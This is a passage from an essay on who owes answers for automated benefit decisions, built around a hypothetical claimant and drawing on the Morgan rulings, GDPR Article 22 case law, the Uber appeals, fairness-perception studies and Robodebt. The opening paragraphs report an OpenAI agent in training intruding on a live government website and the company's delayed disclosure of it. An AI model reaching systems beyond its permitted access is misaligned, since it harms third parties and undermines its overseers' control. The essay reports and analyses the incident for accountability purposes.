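Kwon was answering as a representative, and his answers only partly fit Kiener's theory. On Kiener's condition, the people at OpenAI who contributed to the intrusion could be answerable for it even if they had taken every reasonable precaution, because anyone who trains agents that can reach the internet has to guard against break-ins. Kwon called the intrusion accidental. Under strict answerability, that can be part of an answer but does not remove the duty to give one. But his fullest explanations concerned the delay, which people at OpenAI had chosen and for which ordinary blame seems appropriate. The reports of the hearing contain much less about who set the agent's limits, or why an agent in training could reach a live government website. Baum and colleagues would put those questions to whoever instructed the agent.

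Kwon also agreed that the government might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not sent the email. Strict answerability, as Kiener describes it, requires people to reply when someone asks. That is enough in the lorry driver's case, because the parents already know that their child is dead. But a person harmed by software may not know that anything has happened. Ana got a letter, but if the agent had instead underpaid her by a few dollars a month, her right to demand an answer would have been of little use unless someone also had a duty to tell her.

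Some of the changes since the discovery address this problem. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, companies will have to report cyber incidents and cases where their AI systems do not behave as intended, and a new regulator will be able to impose heavy penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI company, had told Parliament that reporting was voluntary. The government's statement set no deadline for reports and did not define when a model is out of control, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

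*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a version of the story on the news aggregator HeadTopics, adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Kiener also separates answering from punishment, and companies have less reason to keep quiet if they don't expect every honest report to lead to a fine. The article quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". If he means that ignorance should never be a defence, he is asking for something closer to strict liability. Kiener would let people offer ignorance as an excuse, provided they still came forward to give it.

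## When a person who signs a machine's decision has made it

The rule-setter can owe Ana an answer without having decided her case. The signer seems more like the decider, because the payment does not stop until he approves the stop. If his approval makes him the decider, the office can satisfy even the decider reading by having him click once. Susienka doubted that sign-off would protect the people affected, but her doubt does not settle what a signer would have to do for the decision to be his.

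Officials signed other people's work long before AI existed. Some of the most useful rulings on the practice come from a dispute over the cost of selling cattle.

### "The one who decides must hear"

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order that lowered the rates market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law allowed him to set rates only after a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had listened to the lawyers' arguments. The agencies brought fifty suits against the order, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

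The trial court struck out this allegation as if it did not matter. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court restored it and sent the case back. The Court rejected the idea that the power to set rates belonged to the department as a whole, under which one official could examine the evidence and another could make the findings. It compared the duty to a judge's and said that "the one who decides must hear."

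The Court reasoned that judges treated the Secretary's findings of fact as final because they assumed he had considered the evidence and conscientiously reached the conclusion he thought it justified. If he hadn't, they had no reason to defer to him. Likewise, a tribunal that gives weight to the signer's approval in Ana's case is relying on his having looked at it.

The way the officials had divided the work troubled the Court. The Acting Secretary had heard the arguments but took no responsibility for the order, and the Secretary took responsibility for it without having heard them. If the Secretary had delegated both hearing the arguments and making the order to the same person, the only question would have been whether the law allowed it. Ana's office divides the work in much the same way. The agent goes through her file but can't take responsibility for the result, and the signer takes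 responsibility for it without opening the file.

The Court allowed the Secretary to delegate some of the work. Assistants could make inquiries, an examiner could take the testimony, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it. The arguments could be in writing. But the person who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified them.

He also could not satisfy the law just by declaring that he had done so. The order stated that it followed "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat this as proof, because officials could then avoid the requirement just by claiming to have met it. Similarly, ticking a box marked "I have reviewed this case" would not prove that the signer had reviewed it.

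The ruling interprets a statute about livestock rates, and the Court itself distinguished setting rates from ordinary administration, so it does not follow that every official who stops a benefit must behave like a judge. But the Court's complaint about the division of work would apply wherever an official uses his signature to vouch for findings he has not examined.

### What the Secretary had done

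When the case went back, the Secretary testified about how he had reached his decision. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, all collected before he took office. He had "dipped into" it to get its drift. He took home and read the agencies' written arguments and a transcript of the oral ones. He then met several times with officials of the Bureau of Animal Industry, who had drafted 180 findings, and accepted them with a few changes to the rates. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his own conclusion, he replied that it represented his "own independent reactions" to the findings of the men in the Bureau.

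Ana's signer does far less than this. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court was willing to assume that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough, but it still struck down his order. The officials who drafted the findings had also run the government's side of the case, and the agencies bound by the order did not see the findings until they received the final order. The Court compared this to a judge who lets one side's lawyer write the judgment in private. People in the agencies' position had a right to know what the government proposed, and to reply, before it issued a final order.

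A month later, when it refused to rehear the case, the Court was harsher about the Secretary himself, saying that he had not made the necessary findings based on his own consideration of the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier willingness to assume that he understood the evidence. Perhaps the Court thought that understanding findings is different from making them, which is the distinction that matters for a person who signs a decision.

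The Secretary had at least read the other side's case, so he could have checked the Bureau's description of an agency's costs against the agency's own brief. Ana's signer has only the agent's account. In version A he reads that she was absent for three weeks without explanation, and nothing on his screen contradicts this. An honest subordinate's summary could have misled him in the same way. So a signer can reasonably rely on an agent's summary if he also has Ana's reply to it, but he is in a weak position if nobody has asked her.

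### Whether anyone may ask him

The dispute continued because the agencies had kept charging the old rates, and the court held more than half a million dollars of the difference. In 1939 the Secretary fixed rates for the years in question at the level he had set before. The agencies called him as a witness again and questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied, whom he had consulted, and why he had disregarded an official's memorandum that favoured them.

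In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the fourth ruling in the series, the US Supreme Court upheld the new order and said the Secretary should never have had to answer these questions. It reasoned that examining a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that administrators deserved the same respect. Justice Owen Roberts dissented. He thought the Secretary had clearly ignored the changes in the business since 1933, because almost every cost finding matched the old one to the fourth decimal place.

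Together, the rulings require the decider to hear the case but do not normally let the people affected question him about whether he did. A defendant normally cannot question a juror in this way either. The 1941 ruling therefore supports the idea that the person responsible for weighing Ana's reasons must really weigh them, but not the broader idea that she must be able to question him.

But it relies on a lot of trust. In answering a separate charge of bias, the Court said that it assumed Cabinet officers, like judges, were people "of conscience and intellectual discipline". That assumption is reasonable for a minister who takes a case home to read, but less so for a signer, however conscientious, whose manager allows him thirty seconds a file. The office's software probably also records when he opened each file and for how long, so someone could find out whether he had looked without questioning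 him. An American court might still refuse to consider such records, since the 1941 ruling covered questions about how much the Secretary had read as well as about his reasoning, but the ruling gives the office no excuse for ignoring them.

### Decisions that a machine makes before the human does

European law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

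There are three exceptions. A machine may decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a national or EU law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In all three cases, the person can still give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 22 spells out these rights only for contracts and consent, but the CJEU has held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too. This matters to Ana because a public office would normally rely on such a law.

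Article 22's prohibition resembles the decider reading of respect, since a human must decide unless an exception applies. The exceptions let a machine decide if a human will listen and step in afterwards, which resembles the answerer reading. European lawmakers seem to have regarded a human decider as the normal arrangement and a human reviewer as an acceptable substitute in some cases.

Ana has a further protection in version A. Decisions under the exceptions may be based on health data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both routes require safeguards. Information about a hospital stay is health data, so if the agent used it to stop her payment, a general law allowing the office to automate its work might not be enough to permit this.

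It is difficult to say what counts as a decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German woman was refused a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

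The CJEU held that SCHUFA's production of the credit score was itself a decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU worried that a narrower interpretation would leave people with nobody to ask. The bank had made a decision but generally could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would say it had decided nothing.

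On this view, a human can issue a refusal after a machine has already made the decision that matters. The CJEU looked at what usually happened once the score arrived, which is much easier to establish than what any bank employee had been thinking. However, its ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas Ana's agent and signer belong to the same office. That office cannot claim that someone else holds the explanation, but it can claim that its own signer made the decision and that the processing was therefore not "solely" automated.

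### What Ana could demand if the agent decided

The office has a good reason to make that claim, because the GDPR guarantees certain explanations only to people subject to a solely automated decision. The CJEU's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, describes what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment indicated that she could not afford it. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

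A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information the customer should have received. His list included the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement.

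So the log of Ana's case would not be enough by itself, although an official could use it to write the explanation. The CJEU suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The office could tell Ana that the payment would have continued if her record had shown a hospital admission on those dates, which would lead her directly to the mistake. As Lima and colleagues feared, a badly worded explanation of this kind could make the outcome look like her fault, so the letter should not suggest that she ought to have supplied the record.

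Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected its method. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country may not make a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access.

The word "actually" in the ruling has a similar effect to the rule in *Chenery*, since a plausible reason that somebody finds later would not describe what the system did. But the CJEU said the explanation mainly exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision. Ana could receive such an explanation without learning who, if anyone, thought the result was right.

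### Uber's human reviewers

If any signature made a decision human, a company could avoid these duties by hiring someone to click a button. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this in three linked judgments in April 2023 about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income, and nobody at Uber had spoken to them personally. When they asked for information about their data, Uber replied that human staff had checked the algorithm's conclusions.

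The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not. According to Turner (2023), a barrister, it found that on the facts the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", and so treated the decisions as solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also rejected Uber's reliance on trade secrets. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, while the fourth had not shown enough to succeed. When Uber failed to comply, a court in Amsterdam ordered it that October to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

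BDK Advokati concludes that the human who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This is a sensible minimum, but Ana's signer might meet it. Nothing in her case suggests that he lacks the power to refuse, and he may know the benefit rules well. But he lacks time, or a reason to use his power. The drivers' case suggests that a court may also look at what a reviewer did, which would count against the signer.

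Under the Amsterdam ruling, if the signer does nothing useful, the law treats Ana as the subject of an automated decision, and she can demand a human's intervention and an explanation. If he examines her case carefully, the decision is his, and she may lose those rights while gaining a human decider. She is worst off when he does just enough to make the decision human in law but not enough to catch a misread hospital stay, because she then has neither a proper decider nor the protections meant to compensate for not having one.

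### What a record of approvals can show

Counting how often a signer refuses to sign is an obvious but fallible way to tell whether he considers each decision. The count can make a careful signer look careless, or a careless one look careful. The CJEU used somewhat similar evidence when it relied on the finding that banks nearly always followed a low score.

In the earlier example, an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 stopped payments. A perfect signer would refuse only those 20, so he would agree with the agent 98 per cent of the time. If he handled 50 files in a week, he would expect to find one mistake, and in about a third of such weeks he would find none. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a signer isn't checking the files. He might also refuse more files without checking them, by choosing at random or by refusing the 20 that take longest to read.

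The office could learn more by adding test files to his queue. It could create 40 fictional claimants whose payments plainly should not stop, and have the agent's summaries recommend stopping all of them. If he catches 36, he is examining the files, but if he catches only two, the agent is making the decisions. Ana needs to know whether a mistake in her file would have made any difference to him, and the test measures that without affecting any real claimant.

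Such a test would still not prove that the signer examined Ana's case, since he may be careful in the morning and exhausted by four o'clock. But an office that never runs one has little basis for telling her that an official considered it.

### The moral crumple zone

Some offices may prefer not to know whether the person who signs has made the decision. If the agent wrongly stops a payment, the signature gives them someone to discipline. The signer then becomes the "moral crumple zone" that Yeung warned about, using the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase. He takes the blame in place of the managers who bought the agent and the company that supplied it.

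If the signer has thirty seconds for each file, he can approve 1,000 stopped payments in eight hours and twenty minutes. If he needs 15 minutes to open a claimant's records, compare them with the agent's summary and think about the result, the same files take 250 hours. Nobody could reasonably blame him for failing to do that much work in a day. He can be at fault for telling Ana that he reviewed her file, or for never warning his manager that he couldn't, but these are smaller faults than misjudging her case.

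Holding the signer responsible for his signature can help Ana by giving him a motive to look at her file, provided he has the time. If he doesn't, the threat only adds to the injustice, and he may start refusing files that confuse him without getting any better at spotting the wrong ones. If he formed no view of Ana's case in March, punishing him in June would not make him the person who decided it.

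### Whether the signer must have judged the standards

Even a person with enough time and authority may not have made the decision they sign. Walton's *The Decision No One Authored* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that a person can fully control a decision without authoring it. They may have the power to override the system, their employer may encourage them to use it, and they may have to answer for the outcome. But if they never exercise judgment about the terms on which the decision depends, which Walton calls the evaluative frame, they have only inherited those terms from the machine.

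In Version A, the agent tells the signer that Ana was absent for three weeks without explanation and that the rules end a payment after two. He has plenty of time, so he checks the rule and confirms that her absence exceeds the limit. He has the power to refuse but sees no reason to. But the agent has already settled the only question that mattered by classifying Ana's stay in hospital as an absence. The signer checks the answer to a question he didn't choose and doesn't think to ask a different one.

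Walton thinks that fluent systems make this more likely, because people are more inclined to accept the whole framing of a result that looks confident and finished. More accurate systems increase the temptation, since a good record is a sound reason to defer. If a system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 files, a signer who spends 15 minutes on each file works twelve and a half hours for every mistake he finds. If a better system makes only two, he works 125 hours for each. Twelve and a half hours may be worth spending to save someone from wrongly losing an income. After 125 hours of finding nothing, even a conscientious official will probably begin to skim.

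Walton names five points at which people most easily skip the judgment that authorship requires: choosing the ends a system serves, setting the standards for its outputs, verifying those outputs, accepting them for action, and settling the final form that someone will answer for. Authorship requires this judgment whether or not the machine is conscious and whether or not its output is right. So the requirement applies to version B, where a critic who cares only about errors would have no objection.

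Taken strictly, however, it is too demanding. The official who applies the savings limit didn't choose it and may never have considered whether it is fair. Judges apply statutes they would have voted against. The Secretary of Agriculture had to set rates by standards that Congress had laid down. If deciding a case required having judged the standards that apply to it, hardly any official would ever have decided one, and a signer would be no worse than the careful clerk the office used to employ.

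The requirement could also be too easy to meet. Walton allows that an institution may be the author, so Ana's office could assign the ends to the minister, the standards to the rule-setter, verification to a testing team and acceptance to the signer. Someone would be responsible for each of the five points, but none of these people would have asked whether Ana was ill. The US Supreme Court objected to the same arrangement, with fewer people, in 1936.

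A more moderate version avoids both problems. The signer needn't have judged whether there should be a savings limit, because lawmakers did that and can defend it. But he must have judged whatever the rule leaves open in Ana's case. In version B this is almost nothing. If the rule excuses absences for "good reason", he has to decide for himself whether looking after a sick sister counts. In version A he has to judge whether the dates describe an absence at all, since the rule applies only if they do.

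### A test for Ana's signer

For the signer to count as the person who decided Ana's case, four things should be true before the payment stops:

1. He can refuse to sign, and refusing will not harm him.
2. He has considered the evidence on which the result depends, including anything Ana has said about it, as well as the agent's conclusion.
3. He has settled for himself every question that the rule leaves open in her case.
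4. The reasons the office gives Ana are reasons on which he acted, and he would stand by them.

The signer in Ana's case could refuse, but he fails the other three conditions. A quick way to check is to ask whether he would still have signed if the agent had made the same recommendation but the file had plainly shown Ana in hospital on the dates in question. If so, his signature depended on the agent and not on her circumstances. This test applies to the signer the CJEU's question about how a change in the data would have altered a machine's result.

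He can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose he opens the hospital record, notices the odd format, wonders whether it shows a discharge and wrongly concludes that it does. The payment still stops, but now a person has misjudged Ana's case, and she can ask him how, or blame him if he was careless. He can also pass without ever disagreeing with the agent. In version B he can compare the balance with the limit, see that there is no exception to consider, and sign within a minute or two.

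The fourth condition concerns what he could say to Ana, but it doesn't give her a right to question him. Offices may have good reasons to protect their staff from direct calls, as courts protect jurors. She can still receive his reasons in writing or hear them from a representative, provided they are his own.

The second condition takes the most work to meet, but the cattle rulings suggest a way to reduce that work. In 1938 the Court required the government to show people what it proposed before issuing a final order. Similarly, the office could write to Ana before it stops the payment, tell her that the agent has found three weeks of unexplained absence, and ask for her account. If she answers that she was in hospital, the signer has two conflicting accounts and would have to be very careless not to open the record.

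A signer should not treat the lack of a reply as agreement, because someone as ill as Omega Young was when Indiana cut her off may miss a letter as easily as an appointment. If the office doesn't have 15 minutes for every file, the signer could spend that long on files where the claimant receives a disability payment and nobody has replied, and less time on a disputed bank balance that both sides can read.

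Some offices will decide that even this costs too much, and for a fixed savings limit they may be justified in letting the agent decide alone. But then they should drop the signature. An official's name on the letter suggests to Ana that a person considered her case, so she may not think to demand it. In the EU, a letter stating that software stopped her payment would alert her that she can ask for a human to intervene.

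## What people affected by automated decisions ask for

Ana might be content with a letter that has an official's name on it, even if the official never opened her file. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged the fairness of decisions about bail, prison sentences and arbitration. The decision came from a human, from an algorithm, or from a human who looked at the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. People thought the algorithm was less fair than the human, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even minimally.

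It disappeared among white and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals. Perhaps a judge's presence is less reassuring to people who expect courts to treat them badly. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where a reviewer who does almost nothing makes a flawed system look legitimate. The signer in Ana's office could have that effect on most of the people who get his letters.

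Nearly all the research on this subject uses vignettes, short invented cases that participants read and rate. Researchers can change one detail, such as who decides, and measure the effect. But the participants don't lose their rent money or spend a morning on the telephone, so their ratings are at best a rough guide to what Ana would feel.

### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, used the same three kinds of case with a large American sample. They varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the person had a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer overall, but a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and an understandable decision also narrowed the gap between them. An algorithmic judge could seem as fair as a human one if only the algorithmic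 process included a hearing.

That comparison is closer to Ana's situation than one between an ideal judge and a machine. An official with thirty seconds for each file will not hear her, but the office could easily have the agent ask for her side before it stops the payment. If the experiments are a good guide, she would think this process fairer than a human decision without a hearing.

Chen and colleagues also explored why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference than beliefs about whether the judge understood the person's position or let them have their say. The researchers suggest that the preference might fade if people learned that the algorithm made fewer mistakes. This is some evidence against Tasioulas's view that the offenders who preferred a human judge had sensed something valuable apart from accuracy. But the analysis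 was exploratory, and people rating a story about sentencing may care about different things from people who have been sentenced.

The study also dates from before ChatGPT, when most people had never talked with a machine that could discuss their case. Someone who imagines such a machine as a judge today might value the hearing more, or might trust it less after seeing a chatbot invent things.

Giving reasons also makes public decisions seem fairer, according to Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) compared explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision, using an invented loan application and 267 participants. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. Human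 oversight had no detectable effect.

This last result seems to conflict with the finding that a human reviewer closes the gap. A sample of 267 may be too small to detect a modest effect, and people may care more about human involvement when the decision is about prison. For Ana, the loan study suggests that an office that can fund only one improvement should choose the reviewer she can turn to over the signer she will never hear from.

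### Feeling respected and feeling like an object

To find out whether people feel less respected by a machine, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, asked 446 North American workers to imagine that they worked for an invented company. Either a manager or "an AI algorithm" decided about their training, bonus, promotion or dismissal, among other things. Participants then rated how far the decider had treated them with dignity and respect, and how far it had treated them as an object. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and the averages were as follows:

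| Decision | Treated with respect | Treated as an object |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, favourable | 3.88 | 2.53 |
| AI, favourable | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| Manager, unfavourable | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| AI, unfavourable | 2.92 | 3.62 |

When the news was bad, people felt about equally disrespected by the manager and the AI (the difference of 0.14 was not statistically significant), but they felt much more like an object when the AI had decided. Even people who got good news from the AI felt more like an object than people the manager turned down, although they also felt more respected.

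So the two ratings measure different things. People's sense of being respected depended heavily on whether they got what they wanted. A participant in a later study by some of the same researchers said, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result". The sense of being an object depended more on who decided. If Susienka is right that a machine can treat everyone the same without recognising anyone, we would expect its decisions to make people feel like objects. But human decisions can do this too. In the later study, someone whom a human had refused scarce medical equipment or an organ complained of having been "treated as a number in an equation".

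That later study, *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), had 478 participants, also in North America. Some imagined having symptoms that a health professional or an AI app did or did not diagnose as an illness. Others imagined needing a kidney or a ventilator, which the professional or the app gave them or withheld. In the diagnosis cases, people felt more respected by the human whether or not they were diagnosed. In the kidney and ventilator cases, who decided made no significant difference to how respected they felt, but getting the kidney or ventilator made a large one. In both kinds of case, they felt more like an object when the app decided.

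Tasioulas had supposed that patients might not care whether a diagnosis came from a human or a machine, as long as it was accurate. These ratings count against that, though not decisively. The app in the study did the whole job, including examining the patient's eyes, so people may have missed a doctor's attention rather than a human diagnosis. A patient whose doctor explained the app's finding might not have minded that the diagnosis came from a machine.

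A disability payment is more like a ventilator than a diagnosis, because one outcome is obviously good and the other obviously bad. Ana's rating of how respectfully the office treated her would therefore probably depend mostly on whether she kept her money. Such ratings are a poor test of version B, in which a correct decision takes her money away. She might rate a careful, courteous official who applied the limit below a careless one who overlooked it.

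Neither study examined the things that matter to Darwall, which are whether participants could have objected and whether anyone would have had to reply. A manager who says no kindly but refuses to discuss it might score well on the questions about dignity and still reject the person's authority to demand a reason.

### Whom people blame

People readily blame machines, but they still blame humans as well. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments based on real bail cases from Florida, each with about 200 Americans. In one, a human judge followed the advice of another judge or an AI program. In the other, a human judge or an AI program made the decision. Participants read what had happened, including whether the defendant went on to commit another crime, and rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decider.

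Participants blamed the program about as much as the human, though they were not keen to blame either. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decider, whether human or program, should justify what it had done. They expected this as much from a program that decided on its own as from a judge. They gave the human judge more credit for good outcomes and thought humans were more responsible for carrying out the task.

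This could be evidence that people want to address the decider, even when it is a machine. But "The program should justify its decision" can mean that the program owes the defendant its reasons, or that the court should not use a program whose reasons it cannot obtain. Lima and colleagues take it as a demand for interpretable AI systems. Participants also judged the program and the human about equally liable to compensate anyone harmed. A program has no assets, so participants probably weren't thinking much about what it could do.

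In three later studies with 1,153 Americans, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) looked more closely at the people behind the system. In one story, an AI system rejected a job applicant named Taylor. In another, it told a hospital that Taylor was not an urgent case, and in some versions Taylor died after waiting eight hours. The system gave no explanation, an ordinary one such as a lack of experience, or a discriminatory one such as "because Taylor is a woman".

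The ordinary explanation did not change whom people blamed. The discriminatory one led them to blame the developer much more and the company or hospital somewhat more, but barely changed how much they blamed the AI. When Taylor died, blame of the hospital rose most. In an earlier paper, Lima and others had worried that a system that explains itself would draw blame away from its makers. These results give that worry little support, at least for a one-sentence explanation. A fluent agent that apologises and argues might still do so.

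How much people blamed the AI depended mainly on what they thought about blaming machines at all. Of the 993 people whose comments the researchers could classify, 174 rejected the idea outright and hardly blamed the system. Another 417 pointed to the machine's own part in the decision and blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. They also blamed the developer slightly more than others did. So someone who gets angry with the agent in Ana's office may still blame whoever set the rules.

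People said that humans ought to make sure such decisions are right. In the last of the three studies, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, the developer's at 4.33 and the AI's at 3.27. On that view, the organisation that uses the system is the most responsible. Ana, too, would presumably write to the office before writing to the software company.

All these participants were judging what had happened to somebody else, like Ana's neighbour, who may blame the office but has no complaint of his own. People who have had an automated decision go against them can say more about what they wanted, and many in Australia have done so.

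### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The scheme compared the yearly income the tax office had recorded for a person with the income they had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. If the figures did not match, the person had to explain why. If they did not reply, or could not find the payslips, the system usually divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

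Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in six months, loses his job, and spends the next six months on benefits, correctly reporting that he earns nothing. Averaging his income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights for which he claimed benefits, so he seems to have hidden A$13,000 of wages and to owe the government money. This could happen to anyone who worked irregularly, as people on benefits often do.

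The scheme was far simpler than an AI agent. Dividing by 26 is easy to explain, and an official could have shown the man on one page why he did not owe anything. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out in 2017 that the early letters left out the scheme's helpline number. Many people who got through could not find anyone to tell them how the agency had calculated the debt. They had to prove that they did not owe it, sometimes with payslips several years old, while debt collectors pursued them. Before the scheme, staff had checked such discrepancies by hand and could ask employers for records.

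In November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court, the government conceded that averaging gave it no legal basis for the claim. By then it had demanded more than A$1.7 billion from roughly 430,000 people. It refunded what it had collected and dropped the rest. In 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, without admitting liability.

Most of the victims had their money back well before the government had to explain publicly why it had taken it. It had to do so at a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to appear, which heard evidence in 2022 and 2023. The commission's report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and said it had made many people feel like criminals.

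The witnesses included people who had received the debts, and the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them. Ministers also testified, and they answered in very different ways. Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister. He said his department had advised him that the scheme needed no new law. The commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the department's earlier advice had changed. He rejected the finding. In the terms of Ana's case, he was a rule-setter, and the commission did not accept his excuse.

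Stuart Robert, who was responsible for the agency when the scheme ended, told the commission that he had publicly defended the scheme despite his private doubts, because ministers have to support the government's decisions. As a representative, he had been open to questions throughout, but he gave reasons he did not believe, so the people who heard them learned only what the government was prepared to say. If someone with a debt had been able to phone him in 2019, they might have learned no more than they would have from a recorded message.

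Victims still did not know who would face consequences. The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter so that publicity would not prejudice later proceedings. In 2024 the Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times, but it named only two of them. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate the people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after the victims' lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case.

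Robodebt partly supports each reading of respect. The averaging rule would have been just as unlawful if clerks had applied it with a calculator, and the victims most obviously lacked someone who had to explain the debt and could cancel it. That favours the answerer reading. But a member of staff who had to settle the man's case herself might have asked where he was supposed to have been working while he was on benefits. The system instead sent him the question and treated his failure to reply as an answer.

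Robodebt is a weaker guide to version B because its central method was wrong. People who had to disprove a debt they never owed may be angry about the mistake, the burden of proof, the letters or the silence, and the scheme was not an experiment that could separate these causes.

### Being unable to make sense of an injury

The silence may itself have caused harm. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use the term "hermeneutic harm", or harm related to interpretation, for what people suffer when they cannot make sense of something bad that has happened to them or come to terms with it. They argue that AI makes this more likely, even when the system is well designed and nobody misuses it.

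Suppose Ana's letter says only that her payment has ended. She might think that she filled in a form wrongly, that a neighbour reported her, or that the office believes she is pretending to be ill. She would act and feel differently in each case, but she can't tell which is true. People usually resolve this kind of uncertainty by asking whoever was responsible. A man hit by a car can begin to see the accident differently if he learns that the driver was trying to avoid a child. If he can't find out whether the driver was avoiding a child, drunk or malicious, he may go over all three possibilities for years.

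When an AI agent handles her case, Ana may have nobody to ask who knows the answers to her questions. She can learn from the log that the agent misread a date, which would answer some of them. The log won't show her whether anyone had thought about people in hospital, or whether the office cares about the mistake. The rule-setter could tell her both. Kiener's claim that he owes her an answer even if he was not at fault matters in practice, because she may need that answer just as much if nobody was careless.

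The office chose an arrangement that left Ana with no one to ask why, and it could have chosen a different one. That is a reason to count her confusion against the arrangement, along with the number of wrong decisions. Someone who falls ill at thirty or loses a house in a flood can't ask anyone why either, and we don't usually think anybody has wronged them by being silent. Whether the office wronged Ana by leaving her confused depends on whether it owed her someone to ask.

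A false explanation can also make sense of an injury. If the office sent Ana a plausible letter generated by a model with no information about why the agent stopped the payment, it would clear up her confusion by deceiving her.

### What people feel and what the office owes them

Experiments in which people judge machines to be less fair don't establish that respect requires a human decider. That perception disappears when a human glances at the output, so if it were a reliable sign that people had been wronged, the signer in Ana's office would have removed the wrong. It is better to say that the participants were mistaken about the signer, but then their view of the machine isn't reliable evidence either.

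Opponents of the decider reading face the same difficulty. The study of robot judges shows that people think a hearing before a machine makes the procedure fairer, but they could be wrong. An office therefore can't infer from the study that nothing is lost if it gives people such a hearing. In Darwall's terms, people's satisfaction is the wrong kind of reason for concluding that a hearing before a machine is all they are owed.

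People's feelings matter to some parts of the argument. Tasioulas's remark about patients and diagnoses is a claim about what people care about, so evidence can count against it. Rubel and colleagues ask what people could reasonably endorse. If most people object to an arrangement even after they understand it, that is a weak reason to think the objection is reasonable. It is weak because Bankins and Formosa found that people's sense of fair treatment depends so much on whether the decision went in their favor.

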